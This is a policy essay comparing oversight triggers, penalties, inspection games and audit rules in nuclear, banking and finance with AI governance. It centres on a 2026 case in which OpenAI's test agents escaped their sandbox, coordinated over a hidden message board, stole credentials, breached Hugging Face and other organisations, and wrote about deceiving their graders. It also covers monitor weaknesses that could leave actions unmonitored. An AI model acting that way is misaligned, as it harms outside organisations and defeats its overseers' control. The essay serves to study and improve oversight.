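It is hard to tell how well the matrix works. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* lists 90 of 95 reactors in the best category for 2025 and the other five in the next. Either good performance or lenient grading would produce that result. The NRC itself finds clear evidence that performance has improved since the system began in 2000. In March 2026 it voted for changes that, with others already made or proposed, reduce routine inspection hours by 38%, according to its *Realizing Efficiencies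 in the Reactor Oversight Process*.

### What happened to the bank rule after 2008

The FDIC (2024) says prompt corrective action is meant to resolve banks' problems through early intervention. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) found that it had not prevented widespread losses in the financial crisis. More than 300 banks had failed since 2007, at an estimated cost to the deposit insurance fund of almost $60 billion. Every bank that went through the process for lack of capital and then failed caused a loss to the fund. As a share of assets, these losses were similar to those from failed banks that had never entered the process.

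GAO's main explanation was that capital is a lagging indicator. Bad loans, poor earnings and weak management usually appear before a bank's capital falls, so by the time it does, the bank may be beyond rescue. Suppose a bank reports assets of $100 million and owes $98 million, which puts its equity at the critical level of 2%. If its assets turn out to be worth 10% less than reported, the bank has $90 million to repay $98 million. Even if the regulator closes the bank that day, there is a loss of $8 million.

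GAO had already called capital a lagging indicator in its 1991 report, and did so again in 2007, when it also found that regulators were generally applying the rule correctly. In 1991, Congress required regulators to act when a bank's capital was too low. A companion section required them to set standards for management, earnings and asset quality, but let them decide whether to act when a bank fell short of those standards.

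More than 80% of the failed banks had been on a regulatory watch list, on average for more than a year, but in many cases the regulators took no enforcement action or acted only in the last days before the bank failed or entered the process. This is the strongest evidence against relying on discretion, because officials had the information and the power to act. It also shows that a better indicator would not have been enough without a duty to respond to it.

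GAO tested other measures and found that asset quality and liquidity were important predictors of bank failure. It recommended that regulators consider additional triggers, and they generally agreed. *Fixing prompt corrective action* (Kupiec, 2016) proposes a "nonperforming asset coverage ratio" as an early warning. The current OCC rule still ties its automatic restrictions to capital.

The rule may have done more good than the losses suggest. Regulators told GAO that it helped them close banks in an orderly way and encouraged banks to raise capital. A comparison of failed banks misses the second benefit because it leaves out banks that raised capital in time. The Federal Reserve OIG (2011), the central bank's inspector general, concluded that regulators had applied the rule appropriately, and blamed the sudden economic decline as well as the rule's reliance on capital.

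### Triggers for AI that come too late

Many obvious triggers for action on AI lag in the same way. An incident report follows the incident, and a count of training computation reaches the cap only when the violation is complete. Developers' own thresholds can also lag if they depend on tests of a finished model.

For computation, the latest useful trigger is easy to calculate. Let T be the time a training run needs to reach the cap, D the detection delay and R the response time. A regulator that wants to stop the run before the cap must set its trigger at no more than a fraction

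f = 1 − (D + R) / T

of the cap. In the example of 500 undeclared chips, T is 58 days and D + R is at most five and a half, so a trigger at 90% of the cap would be early enough. With 10,000 chips T is less than three days and f is negative. No trigger based on computation already used can work, however low the regulator sets it. The trigger has to be something that happens before the run, such as the delivery of chips that nobody has registered or a group of chips that stops reporting.

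Earlier signs are also less reliable, so they justify only mild, reversible measures, such as the bank rule's limit on growth. A regulator could similarly bar an operator with unexplained chips from installing new ones until it has accounted for those it already has. This would somewhat delay an honest operator's expansion but would not interrupt service to its customers.

Companies can also stay just short of any published trigger. A bank can postpone crossing one by delaying write-downs of bad loans, and a developer might split one training run into several smaller ones. A second trigger that is harder to manipulate, such as power consumption, would help. Letting officials act on other evidence would also help, provided that somebody checks whether they do.

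### When a penalty deters

So far the aim has been to stop a violation in progress. A response can also discourage the next one. Let p be the probability that the regulator detects a violation, F the penalty and G the gain, which the violator keeps in either case. A company that cares only about its average profit will comply if

pF > G.

This is equivalent to the condition in the discussion of Iklé, because the net loss C is F − G. Suppose an undeclared training run is worth $200 million to a developer and the regulator detects one such run in four. The penalty must then exceed $800 million to deter the developer. A penalty of $1 billion is enough, because its expected cost is $250 million.

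The $1 billion penalty stops deterring the developer if it expects to pay late. If proceedings take three years and the developer discounts future costs at 15% a year, the penalty is equivalent to only $658 million today. Officials may also hesitate to impose such a penalty. In GAO's 1991 sample, they held back in 37 of 72 cases, so a developer might estimate a 50% chance of having to pay.

| Case | Expected cost of violating | Is it above the $200 million gain? |
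|---|---|---|
| Certain and immediate penalty after detection | $250 million | Yes |
| Payment after three years | $164 million | No |
| Immediate payment, imposed half the time | $125 million | No |
| Both | $82 million | No |

With both problems, the penalty would have to be about $2.4 billion to deter. Raising it that far could be self-defeating, because officials become more reluctant to impose a penalty as it grows. Suppose the only sanction is to revoke a licence worth $10 billion, and officials would do so after one finding in 20. The expected cost is again $125 million. A $1 billion fine that they impose after nine findings in ten has an expected cost of $225 million, so it deters better. This is a good argument for middle steps in the pyramid, and it means that the maximum fine in an AI law is, on its own, a poor guide to how well the law deters.

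A company also cannot lose more than it has. If a start-up is worth $500 million, a fine above that amount adds no deterrence, and the chance of detection must exceed 40% to outweigh the same gain. Measures that take effect before the violation pays off, such as cutting power, do not depend on the company's wealth because they reduce G instead of raising F.

### Inspection games

The condition treats p as fixed, but regulators choose how often to inspect and operators try to anticipate them. Game theorists have studied this as an "inspection game" since the 1960s, originally for arms control. In a simple version, the operator decides whether to violate at the same time as the regulator decides whether to inspect. An inspection costs the regulator c and always catches a violation before it does harm. An uninspected violation causes harm L.

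Neither side can settle on a fixed plan. If the regulator always inspects, the operator complies and the inspections seem a waste. If it therefore stops inspecting, the operator violates. The only stable outcome is that both choose at random, with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent:

P(inspect) = G / F and P(violate) = c / L.

With the same gain of $200 million and penalty of $1 billion, an inspection cost of $2 million, and $100 million of harm from an undetected violation, the regulator inspects 20% of the time and the operator violates 2% of the time. Doubling the penalty lowers the inspection rate to 10%, but the operator still violates 2% of the time because the regulator uses the stronger deterrent to save on inspections. In this model, harsher penalties alone do not reduce violations.

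The result changes if the regulator can commit to an inspection rate in advance. Suppose it announces that it will inspect at random, slightly more than 20% of the time, and everyone believes it. The operator then expects to lose by violating, so it always complies. The regulator's average cost falls from $2 million in inspections and harm to about $400,000 in inspections alone. The model is very simple and assumes that both sides know all the numbers and that inspectors never accuse an honest operator. But it explains why a binding rule can achieve more than letting an official decide case by case whether an inspection seems worthwhile.

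The timing of inspections matters as well. Suppose a regulator can make only one inspection a year, in either half, and catching a violation benefits it as much as missing one harms it. The operator's interests are the opposite, and it will violate at most once. If the operator can predict which half the regulator will inspect, it will violate in the other. The regulator's best plan is to inspect in the first half with a probability of only one third, because saving the inspection deters a violation in the second half, whereas using it leaves the operator free to violate then. Auditing at the same time every year loses the benefit of unpredictability for anything a company can hide between audits.

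A regulator will be tempted to break its commitment, because when every operator complies, inspections find nothing and cutting them looks like an easy saving. Someone therefore has to watch the regulator. Under the bank law, this happens after a bank fails. If the failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million, the regulator's inspector general must examine how the regulator supervised the bank and report within six months on why the loss occurred.

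## From an alert to a pause inside an AI company

When an AI system misbehaves during testing, its developer's staff are usually the first to find out, and they also decide whether the test continues. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI staff had several warnings before the company's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. At least one warning reached people whose job included advising whether to stop a test. OpenAI's account of the case mentions no rule that would have required them to stop it.

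### What staff saw and what they did

An unreleased research model did most of the damage. OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well the model could hack, and had switched off some safeguards so the results would show its full ability. The test environment was supposed to keep the agents off the open internet. The table is based on the technical report OpenAI published in August.

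| Date | Who saw what | What they could do | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents on the internet without permission | Not stated | No response recorded |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerted on-call staff to agents scanning the internal network | Investigate, and advise whether to stop the test | Traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that stopping was not required |
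| 5 July | After a software service failed, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | Take the service offline and cancel the agents' credentials | Did both and rebuilt the service; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had been hacked | Ask Hugging Face, and search OpenAI's own logs | Asked, as a customer, whether the hack affected OpenAI's data |
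| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity in OpenAI's systems | Stop the tests | Began stopping them five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Contact Hugging Face and block the tests | Did both, and recognised OpenAI's role |

It is unclear whether the team that noticed the escape in late May told anyone else. Agents had begun probing Hugging Face earlier, on 13 May, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. OpenAI missed this at the time, and much of it became known only in September, when an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found the traces. He thinks catching it in May could have prevented the July attack. He may be right, but such signs are much easier to spot afterwards. People familiar with OpenAI's training say several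 tests run at once and produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up, according to The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

The staff on call on 27 June investigated and traced the activity to the right test. Because it was a hacking test, signs of hacking had an innocent explanation, but tracing the activity to the test did not show whether the agents had stayed within its limits. In fact, agents had gained administrator rights over an internal service the day before. OpenAI would probably have lost little by stopping the test, since it could have run it again, so even a small chance of a real problem would have justified stopping.

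OpenAI responded much more forcefully on 5 July and had a rebuilt service running about five and a half hours after it opened the case. However, agents were back on the internet just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July, within a day or so of the restart. The repair had fixed the weaknesses that responders knew about. On 27 June, on-call staff had identified the message board the agents were using to coordinate, but the leaders of incident response still did not know about it. That information seems not to have been passed on when the earlier case was closed. The US reactor regulator reduces this risk by keeping a finding open until inspectors have reviewed the operator's analysis of its causes.

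The account of these early alarms comes largely from OpenAI. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed the case at the company's request. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Their review therefore did not cover the decisions of May and June. The groups found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

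The breach lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI took another week to recognise its role. The alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems. The link to Hugging Face emerged the next day, when Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI's responders had found. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on 21 July.

### Which alarm starts the count

The tests stopped for good on 19 and 20 July, after the brief interruption earlier that month. The response therefore took nearly eight weeks if counted from the escape in late May, or 22 days if counted from the alert on 27 June. The breach began 14 days after the June alert, so even the four-and-a-half-day procedure sketched earlier for missing chips would have been fast enough to stop the tests before it.

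On 19 July, an alert came at 12:03 UTC, but responders didn't begin stopping the tests until 17:37, five and a half hours later. That was too slow, because by 14:43 agents were using stolen credentials to read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, and by 15:59 they controlled one of the underlying machines. A rule that allowed half an hour from the alert would have required stopping the tests by 12:33.

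The two alerts needed different remedies. In June OpenAI had plenty of time and decided to carry on. In July it decided to stop, but making and carrying out that decision took longer than the agents needed.

### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI has since introduced a procedure with time limits, which it described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026). Automated detectors inspect a model's internal activity as the model produces each piece of text. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's written reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern.

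In the most serious cases, when a critical security boundary has likely been violated, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If they cannot determine conclusively within 30 minutes that the flag is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default from June, when the test continued because nobody saw a reason to stop it.

The procedure is only partly automatic. OpenAI's technical report separates what was working in August from what was still to come:

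| Part of the response | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Detecting a severe event and paging staff | Automatic |
| Ending an experiment | Paged staff have the option |
| Pausing after 30 minutes without an answer | Expected of the paged teams |
| Ending an evaluation when nobody responds to the page | In development |
| Halting all evaluations of one type across the company | In development |
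| Fixed responses for each level of severity | In development |
| Rules on who decides about pauses and restarts | To be clarified |

Some press accounts went further than OpenAI's own description. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that unresolved issues would automatically pause the work. OpenAI describes an expectation placed on staff, who may fail to meet it because they are asleep, outranked or unsure.

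The procedure has the trigger, deadline and action that the definition of a binding response requires. Authority is less clear, because three teams share it and OpenAI has not published a rule for what happens if they disagree. In August, OpenAI also had not decided who approves a restart, so the case had no fixed test for closure.

The term "false positive" is also ambiguous. If the procedure had applied on 27 June, staff could have called the alert false because the scanning was part of an authorised hacking test, or real because the agents were using an internal service in a way that nobody had authorised. OpenAI proposes to list the behaviours that require escalation. The list would include unauthorised coordination between agents, so it would settle a case like this one.

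For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the July attack, the monitoring must cover tool use in evaluations and in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error from rewards. For Astra, a stronger model that OpenAI judged on 7 August might have critical hacking ability, it must cover all tool use. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. If the monitors find nothing for a year, OpenAI may be tempted to cut them, as regulators are tempted to cut inspections that find nothing.

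### Would it have caught the attack?

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring system, had it been running, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It has not published the test behind this claim, the time of the first page or the number of false alarms the system would have raised. After the incident, OpenAI re-examined millions of past records of model activity, but it acknowledges that hindsight made the behaviour easier to recognise. It also found that a separate tool, which reviews risky actions in its coding product, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the records it tested. That result is encouraging, but it does not show how the current monitoring system would have performed.

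The claim is still plausible, because OpenAI reports that the models wrote very openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the software that graded them, and a monitor could detect this. It is harder to say how often the monitor also flags ordinary work. A hacking evaluation produces many events that look like attacks, and if the monitor pages three teams every night over harmless tests, they will learn to clear alerts quickly.

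Agents may also be able to get around the monitors. In October, METR and Redwood reported several weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions unmonitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told METR and Redwood it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

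Even if the claim is right, a day's warning would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. OpenAI had two weeks' warning in June.

In a later incident, on 20 September, an agent in a training run escaped its environment and contacted an outside chatbot. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that the run did not stop automatically and continued for two more hours until human reviewers intervened. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the allegation and notes that no court has tested it. If it is true, the response took at least twice as long as the two 30-minute limits allow together. The automatic stop that OpenAI was developing in August would address this kind of delay, at least for evaluations where nobody answers the page.

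### Telling people outside the company

An internal pause does not help an organisation whose systems the agents have already entered. The organisation has to learn of the intrusion before it can change its passwords, check what the agents read and warn the people affected.

In June 2026, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reported this to Australia in September. Bonta's lawsuit, filed on 16 November, refers more broadly to non-public data on Australian government websites, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

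OpenAI did not always know what its agents had done. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI employees learned of the agents' role in an attack on RubyGems, a software code repository, only after an outside group, the Nightingale Collective, found it. By late October, OpenAI's review of past activity had led it to notify more than 100 organisations. The state says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 incidents by the time of the lawsuit. Not all of these incidents were successful attacks.

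A deadline that starts when a developer learns of an incident is little help if the developer has not searched its records. After one confirmed escape, a rule could require the developer to search the records of similar tests by a fixed date and tell every affected organisation it finds. Legal duties can also leave out models that are not on the market. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the EU's duty to report serious incidents applies to models on the market, and the research model was never put on the market.

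In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account linked to the later shootings in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, Canada. It did not refer the case to the police before the shootings. From the company's point of view, it had acted on the flag and could close the case. But a ban only removes the user's access to a product. It does not otherwise restrain them, and the company can no longer see what they do on the account.

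There is a real argument against referring every such account to the police. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 people banned for violent content would later attack someone. If the company referred them all, police would investigate 999 harmless people for each attacker. By the earlier formula, doing so is worthwhile only if preventing an attack is worth more than 999 unnecessary investigations. Many people would accept that trade for a mass shooting if the police could prevent it. The millions of suspicious activity reports that banks file suggest that the police might not be able to follow up on every referral.

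A company could instead refer only the most worrying cases to the police, but someone then has to choose them. It would help to give that job to a person outside the team that handles bans, set a deadline of a day or two, and require a written reason for each decision not to refer a case. The company could later use those reasons to check whether its threshold was too high.

### What companies promise when a model crosses a threshold

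Large AI developers publish frameworks that describe what they will do if a model becomes dangerously capable. The thresholds in these frameworks, like capital ratios in banking, are supposed to settle the response before anyone has a reason to argue about it, but they leave far more to judgement than capital ratios do.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts models into three tiers for some types of risk. In the highest tier for hacking, for example, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. If the risk that remains after safeguards exceeds an acceptable level, OpenAI will not deploy the model until further measures reduce it. OpenAI has sometimes treated a threshold as crossed because it could not rule out that the model had crossed it. OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable through what it calls a "holistic judgment"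 of the evidence, with recommendations from its internal Safety Advisory Group.

The framework's clearest commitment is about deployment. It covers models that OpenAI has released externally, but internal models only in some cases. The research model that led the July attack was never meant for release, so a promise not to release it could not have prevented the attack. The framework also describes how OpenAI sorts and investigates safety incidents, but sets no deadline for containing one.

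A separate document, the Preparedness Framework, contains the "critical" threshold for hacking that OpenAI thought Astra might have reached. OpenAI was rewriting this document in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had good reason to, because the July breach showed that the old rules gave too little attention to training and testing. However, a company that can rewrite a threshold just as a model reaches it can also weaken it. A bank can't do this with its ratios because its regulator sets them.

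Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported at the time that without a significant lead over its competitors, Anthropic would no longer pause.

The case for the change is that a careful company that pauses alone may achieve little if less careful rivals continue, and it loses influence over how the technology develops. The old pledge may also have been hard to believe. A pause could cost billions of dollars, so the company might hesitate to order one, much as a regulator might hesitate to act if its only sanction were to revoke a licence. A more modest promise could protect people better if the company keeps it.

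But under the new condition, the same finding about the same model can lead to a pause one month and not the next because a competitor has caught up. A company's lead doesn't affect how dangerous its model is. The condition also excuses a company from pausing when competition is closest and pressure to cut corners is probably greatest. If every developer adopted it, none would have to pause in a close race, however alarming their findings.

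### When a finding stopped the work

OpenAI paused several times in 2026, at considerable cost. Immediately after it recognised its role in the July breach, it stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could resume. On 25 July it halted all training and use of the research model. Four days later it found and shut down another version from the same family. This shows that a company needs a complete inventory of its models to be sure that a pause covers them all.

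In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller runs and evaluations continued. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a pause in "some aspects" of training. A useful announcement would list the models and activities that had stopped and the conditions for restarting them.

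After the escape of 20 September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, and it resumed on 1 October. OpenAI says the pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. California says it lasted five, according to Infobae's *California demandó a OpenAI por agentes de IA que escaparon* (2026). OpenAI is probably counting from the incident and California from the public announcement on 25 September.

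Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its strengthened environments. They found previously unknown flaws and ways to reach the live internet, and OpenAI then made repairs and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It reported finding no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. This is a much better basis for restarting than a service working again, which was the basis in July. Still, OpenAI designed the test, judged the result and announced the restart only on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI has since agreed to admit outside researchers to some internal systems in a pilot programme, though it can withhold material.

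The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer example of a finding that changed a decision before the public was exposed to the model. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, but in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved it. Without a published pass mark, outsiders cannot tell whether a rule required the decision or executives chose it, so they cannot predict what would happen with the next model. In November the release of GPT-6.2 Astra was also uncertain, but OpenAI had not confirmed that any delay was connected with the incidents.

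None of these decisions was a binding response. The July and August pauses followed a breach that the whole industry knew about, while the alert of 27 June, which only OpenAI knew about, did not lead to a pause. The events also differed in severity, so the comparison does not prove that publicity made the difference, but it is a reason to doubt that a company would be equally strict about a finding it could keep to itself.

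California's lawsuit against OpenAI could make it more expensive for a company to break its own rules. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 together, which is far too little to deter OpenAI. The count could be much higher, but the court order the state also wants against unsafe testing would matter more. If the claim about misleading statements succeeds, companies will have a stronger reason to keep the safety promises they publish, but also a reason to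 publish fewer.

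## What an auditor must do with a bad finding

An outside auditor can record a bad finding, report it, and resign or refuse to sign off, but cannot switch off a test, which OpenAI's on-call staff could have done in June. Whether the finding changes anything depends on who must receive it, how soon, and whether the client can withhold it. US law specifies most of this for financial audits, but the AI audit laws of 2026 specify much less.

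### Three grades of control failure

US public companies must have internal controls over their accounts, such as a rule that whoever approves a payment cannot also record it. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates these companies' auditors, sorts control failures into three grades in its standard AS 2201.

A deficiency exists when a control does not let staff prevent or detect errors in the accounts in time during their normal work. It is a material weakness if there is a reasonable possibility that a material error (one large enough to matter to investors) would not be prevented or detected in time. A significant deficiency is less severe but still deserves the attention of the people who oversee the company's financial reporting, usually the audit committee, a group of board members who also hire the auditor.

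| Grade | What the auditor must do | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | Tell management in writing, and let the audit committee know it has done so | Decide whether to fix it |
| Significant deficiency | Tell management and the audit committee in writing | Its chief executive and finance chief must certify that they have told the auditor and audit committee of any they know about |
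| Material weakness | Tell both in writing before issuing its report, and give an adverse opinion on the controls | Disclose the weakness publicly, and not describe its controls as effective |

The adverse opinion applies only to larger companies, where the law requires the auditor to give an opinion on controls. The accounts themselves can still pass if the auditor does enough extra checking to be satisfied that the numbers are right.

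The grade depends on what could go wrong, so a flaw in a control can be a material weakness before anyone has exploited it. An AI auditor who used the same test would grade a leaky test environment by what an agent could reach from it, even if no agent had escaped. Several small failures can also add up to a material weakness.

None of the grades comes with a deadline for repair. In 2019 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) penalised four companies that had reported material weaknesses for seven to ten years in a row. The largest penalty was $200,000. Throughout those years the auditing and public disclosure had worked as intended, and investors who disliked what they read could sell their shares. Most people whom an AI model might harm own no shares in its developer, so publishing a bad finding protects them much less.

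### From the manager's office to the SEC

In 1995, Congress added a stronger procedure for suspected illegal acts as Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act. It starts when an auditor learns of information indicating that an illegal act, however small, "has or may have occurred". The auditor must determine whether the act is likely to have occurred and what it could cost the company, including fines and damages. Unless the matter is clearly inconsequential, the auditor must then inform management as soon as practicable and make sure that the audit committee knows.

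Most cases should end there, with the company correcting the problem. The auditor must report to the full board only if it concludes that the act has a material effect on the accounts, that management and the board have not taken timely and appropriate action, and that this failure would justify a non-standard audit report or the auditor's resignation.

If the auditor reports to the board on a Monday, the company must notify the SEC by the end of Tuesday and give the auditor a copy of the notice. If the auditor has no copy by then, it must send its own report to the SEC by the end of Wednesday. The auditor may resign, but it must still send the report. Investors cannot sue the auditor over what the report says, and the SEC can fine it for wilfully failing to send one.

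So the client cannot suppress a finding that has reached the board. It can still benefit from delay before then, because "as soon as practicable" sets no fixed deadline and an investigation can last months. The duty to report also depends on the auditor's judgement. An auditor who wants to keep a client can avoid that duty by deciding that the effect was not material or that the company's half-hearted remedy was appropriate.

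GAO counted only about 30 reports to the SEC under this procedure from 1996 to the spring of 2003, a period that included the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Companies may have corrected most problems because they knew the auditor would otherwise have to report them. Auditors may also have avoided reaching the conclusion that triggers the report. The frauds of those years make the first explanation hard to accept on its own.

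A company can't hide much by dismissing its auditor, either. A public company must announce a change of auditor within four business days and describe certain recent disagreements. The departing auditor must write a letter saying whether it agrees with the company's account, and the company files that letter with the SEC. If an auditor learns after signing that its report was wrong and the client refuses to tell investors, PCAOB standards require the auditor to tell regulators to stop relying on the report.

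### Who inspects the auditors

In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, argues that auditors put their reputation at stake when they sign, citing Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's books. But the risk to its reputation did not stop Andersen from approving them for years. Congress evidently did not think reputation was enough, because in 2002 it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

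The PCAOB inspects audit firms every year if they audit more than 100 public companies, and at least every three years otherwise. Its inspectors pick some of a firm's audits and check the evidence behind them. In 2024 they found that in 39% of the audits they reviewed, the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, down from 46% in 2023. For the four largest US firms, the figure in 2024 was 20%. The inspectors choose many audits because they are risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, and an audit with too little evidence can still reach the right opinion. Even so, these firms fell short despite having experience, detailed standards and a regulator that can fine them, none of which AI auditors have yet.

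The PCAOB reports faults in individual audits in the public part of its inspection report, without naming the client. It keeps criticism of the audit firm's wider system of quality control confidential for 12 months, then publishes it unless the firm has corrected the faults to the PCAOB's satisfaction within that time. This gives the firm a strong reason to fix them, but relying parties may spend a year trusting a firm that its regulator already knows to be deficient. A year might be tolerable for audits of accounts, but it would be too long for a firm whose clients train a new frontier model every few months, unless the regulator could order the firm to repeat the affected work sooner.

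### Whom an AI auditor must tell

Several arrangements for auditing frontier developers appeared in 2026, and they differ a good deal in legal force.

| Arrangement | Legal force | Who receives a bad finding | Deadline for telling the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | Law that binds auditors | The client | None |
| California SB 813 | Law that sets up a voluntary status for auditors | The client | None |
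| Illinois SB 315 | Law that binds large frontier developers, with audits from 2028 | The developer, which must send the report to the state | 30 days after the developer receives it |
| White House accord | Voluntary | The companies' own arrangements decide | None that anyone can enforce |
| Embedded evaluators | Company promises | The companies' agreements with the evaluators decide | None in law |
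| California's November proposals | None without new legislation | State regulators, in unredacted form | For legislators to set |

California thus regulated AI auditors before it required anyone to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both laws on 9 September. AB 1405 covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. According to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq, a legal news site, the audit report must state the results, the remedies for any deficiencies, the limits of the audit, and whether the client followed its own internal safety standards. That last item would be useful in a case like California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which alleges that the company broke its own policies.

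But the auditor gives this report to the client, and the official digest of the law in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists no other recipient. A client that dislikes the report can keep it private. The report may still come out later, because the auditor must keep it for at least ten years, and the audit firm may not prevent its employees from whistleblowing, as the law defines it, or retaliate against them. These safeguards only help if someone already suspects a problem or is willing to risk their career.

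The state's powers under AB 1405 are over auditors, whom it can investigate, strike off the register and refer to the attorney general. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or take a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version of the bill would also have banned such jobs for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law dropped this, so an auditor who hopes to work for the developer after the audit has a reason to be lenient. In financial auditing, a firm generally cannot audit a company if its chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit for the firm within the past year.

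SB 813 creates a higher status, the independent verification organisation, for auditors who can show expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to engage one. A developer may pay the verifier market rates, provided that the payment does not depend on the result. Each year the verifier must report to the state and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding, but it does not have to report what it found at any client. The state must write procedures for suspending or removing a verifier, but the law sets no period for correcting faults, whereas the PCAOB allows 12 months.

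The law gives developers one reason to buy an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The law firm thinks courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. As worded, the law makes an audit relevant even if the developer ignored a damning report. But a court would presumably want to read the report, which could then help the plaintiff more than the developer. A developer's lawyers may well see this and advise against asking for a written opinion on anything that looks bad.

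The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, requires a state agency to publish its criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than the law required, and to start the auditor register by 1 December 2027, 13 months earlier. The ban on unregistered auditors still begins in 2029. The order places no duty on AI companies. It requires the agency to recommend, by 16 November, whether the state should require verifiers inside frontier laboratories, independent checks of developers' safety documents and a "kill switch" for frontier models. The headline of NDTV Profit's *Reining In Silicon Valley?* (2026) wrongly stated that California had mandated a kill switch.

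Illinois's law goes furthest of the three. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) notes that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July, before the two California laws were signed. Audits are compulsory under SB 315, and the state gets the report whatever the result. The Transparency Coalition adds that the law has rules on the auditor's access and on keeping and publishing results.

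There is still a gap compared with Section 10A, because the 30 days start only when the developer receives the finished report. If an auditor discovers in March that a developer has disabled a safeguard, and signs the report in December, the state could learn of it the following January. A developer could also end the contract before the auditor signs and hire another firm. The developer would still have to produce an audit eventually, but the first auditor's findings might never reach the state. Requiring the departing auditor to write to the state within a few days, as in financial audit, would close this gap at little expense.

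### New York City's audit law

New York City has enforced an AI audit duty since July 2023, which provides some evidence of what happens when enforcement is weak. Local Law 144 covers software that substantially helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer may use it only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also notify candidates in the city.

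The auditor mainly calculates impact ratios, which divide each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. US agencies that enforce employment discrimination law have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 has met the law's audit requirement and may keep using the tool. But anyone who sues the employer under other laws can use the published ratio as evidence.

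*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested whether employers were obeying. For the study, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, as a job applicant might. They found audit results from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

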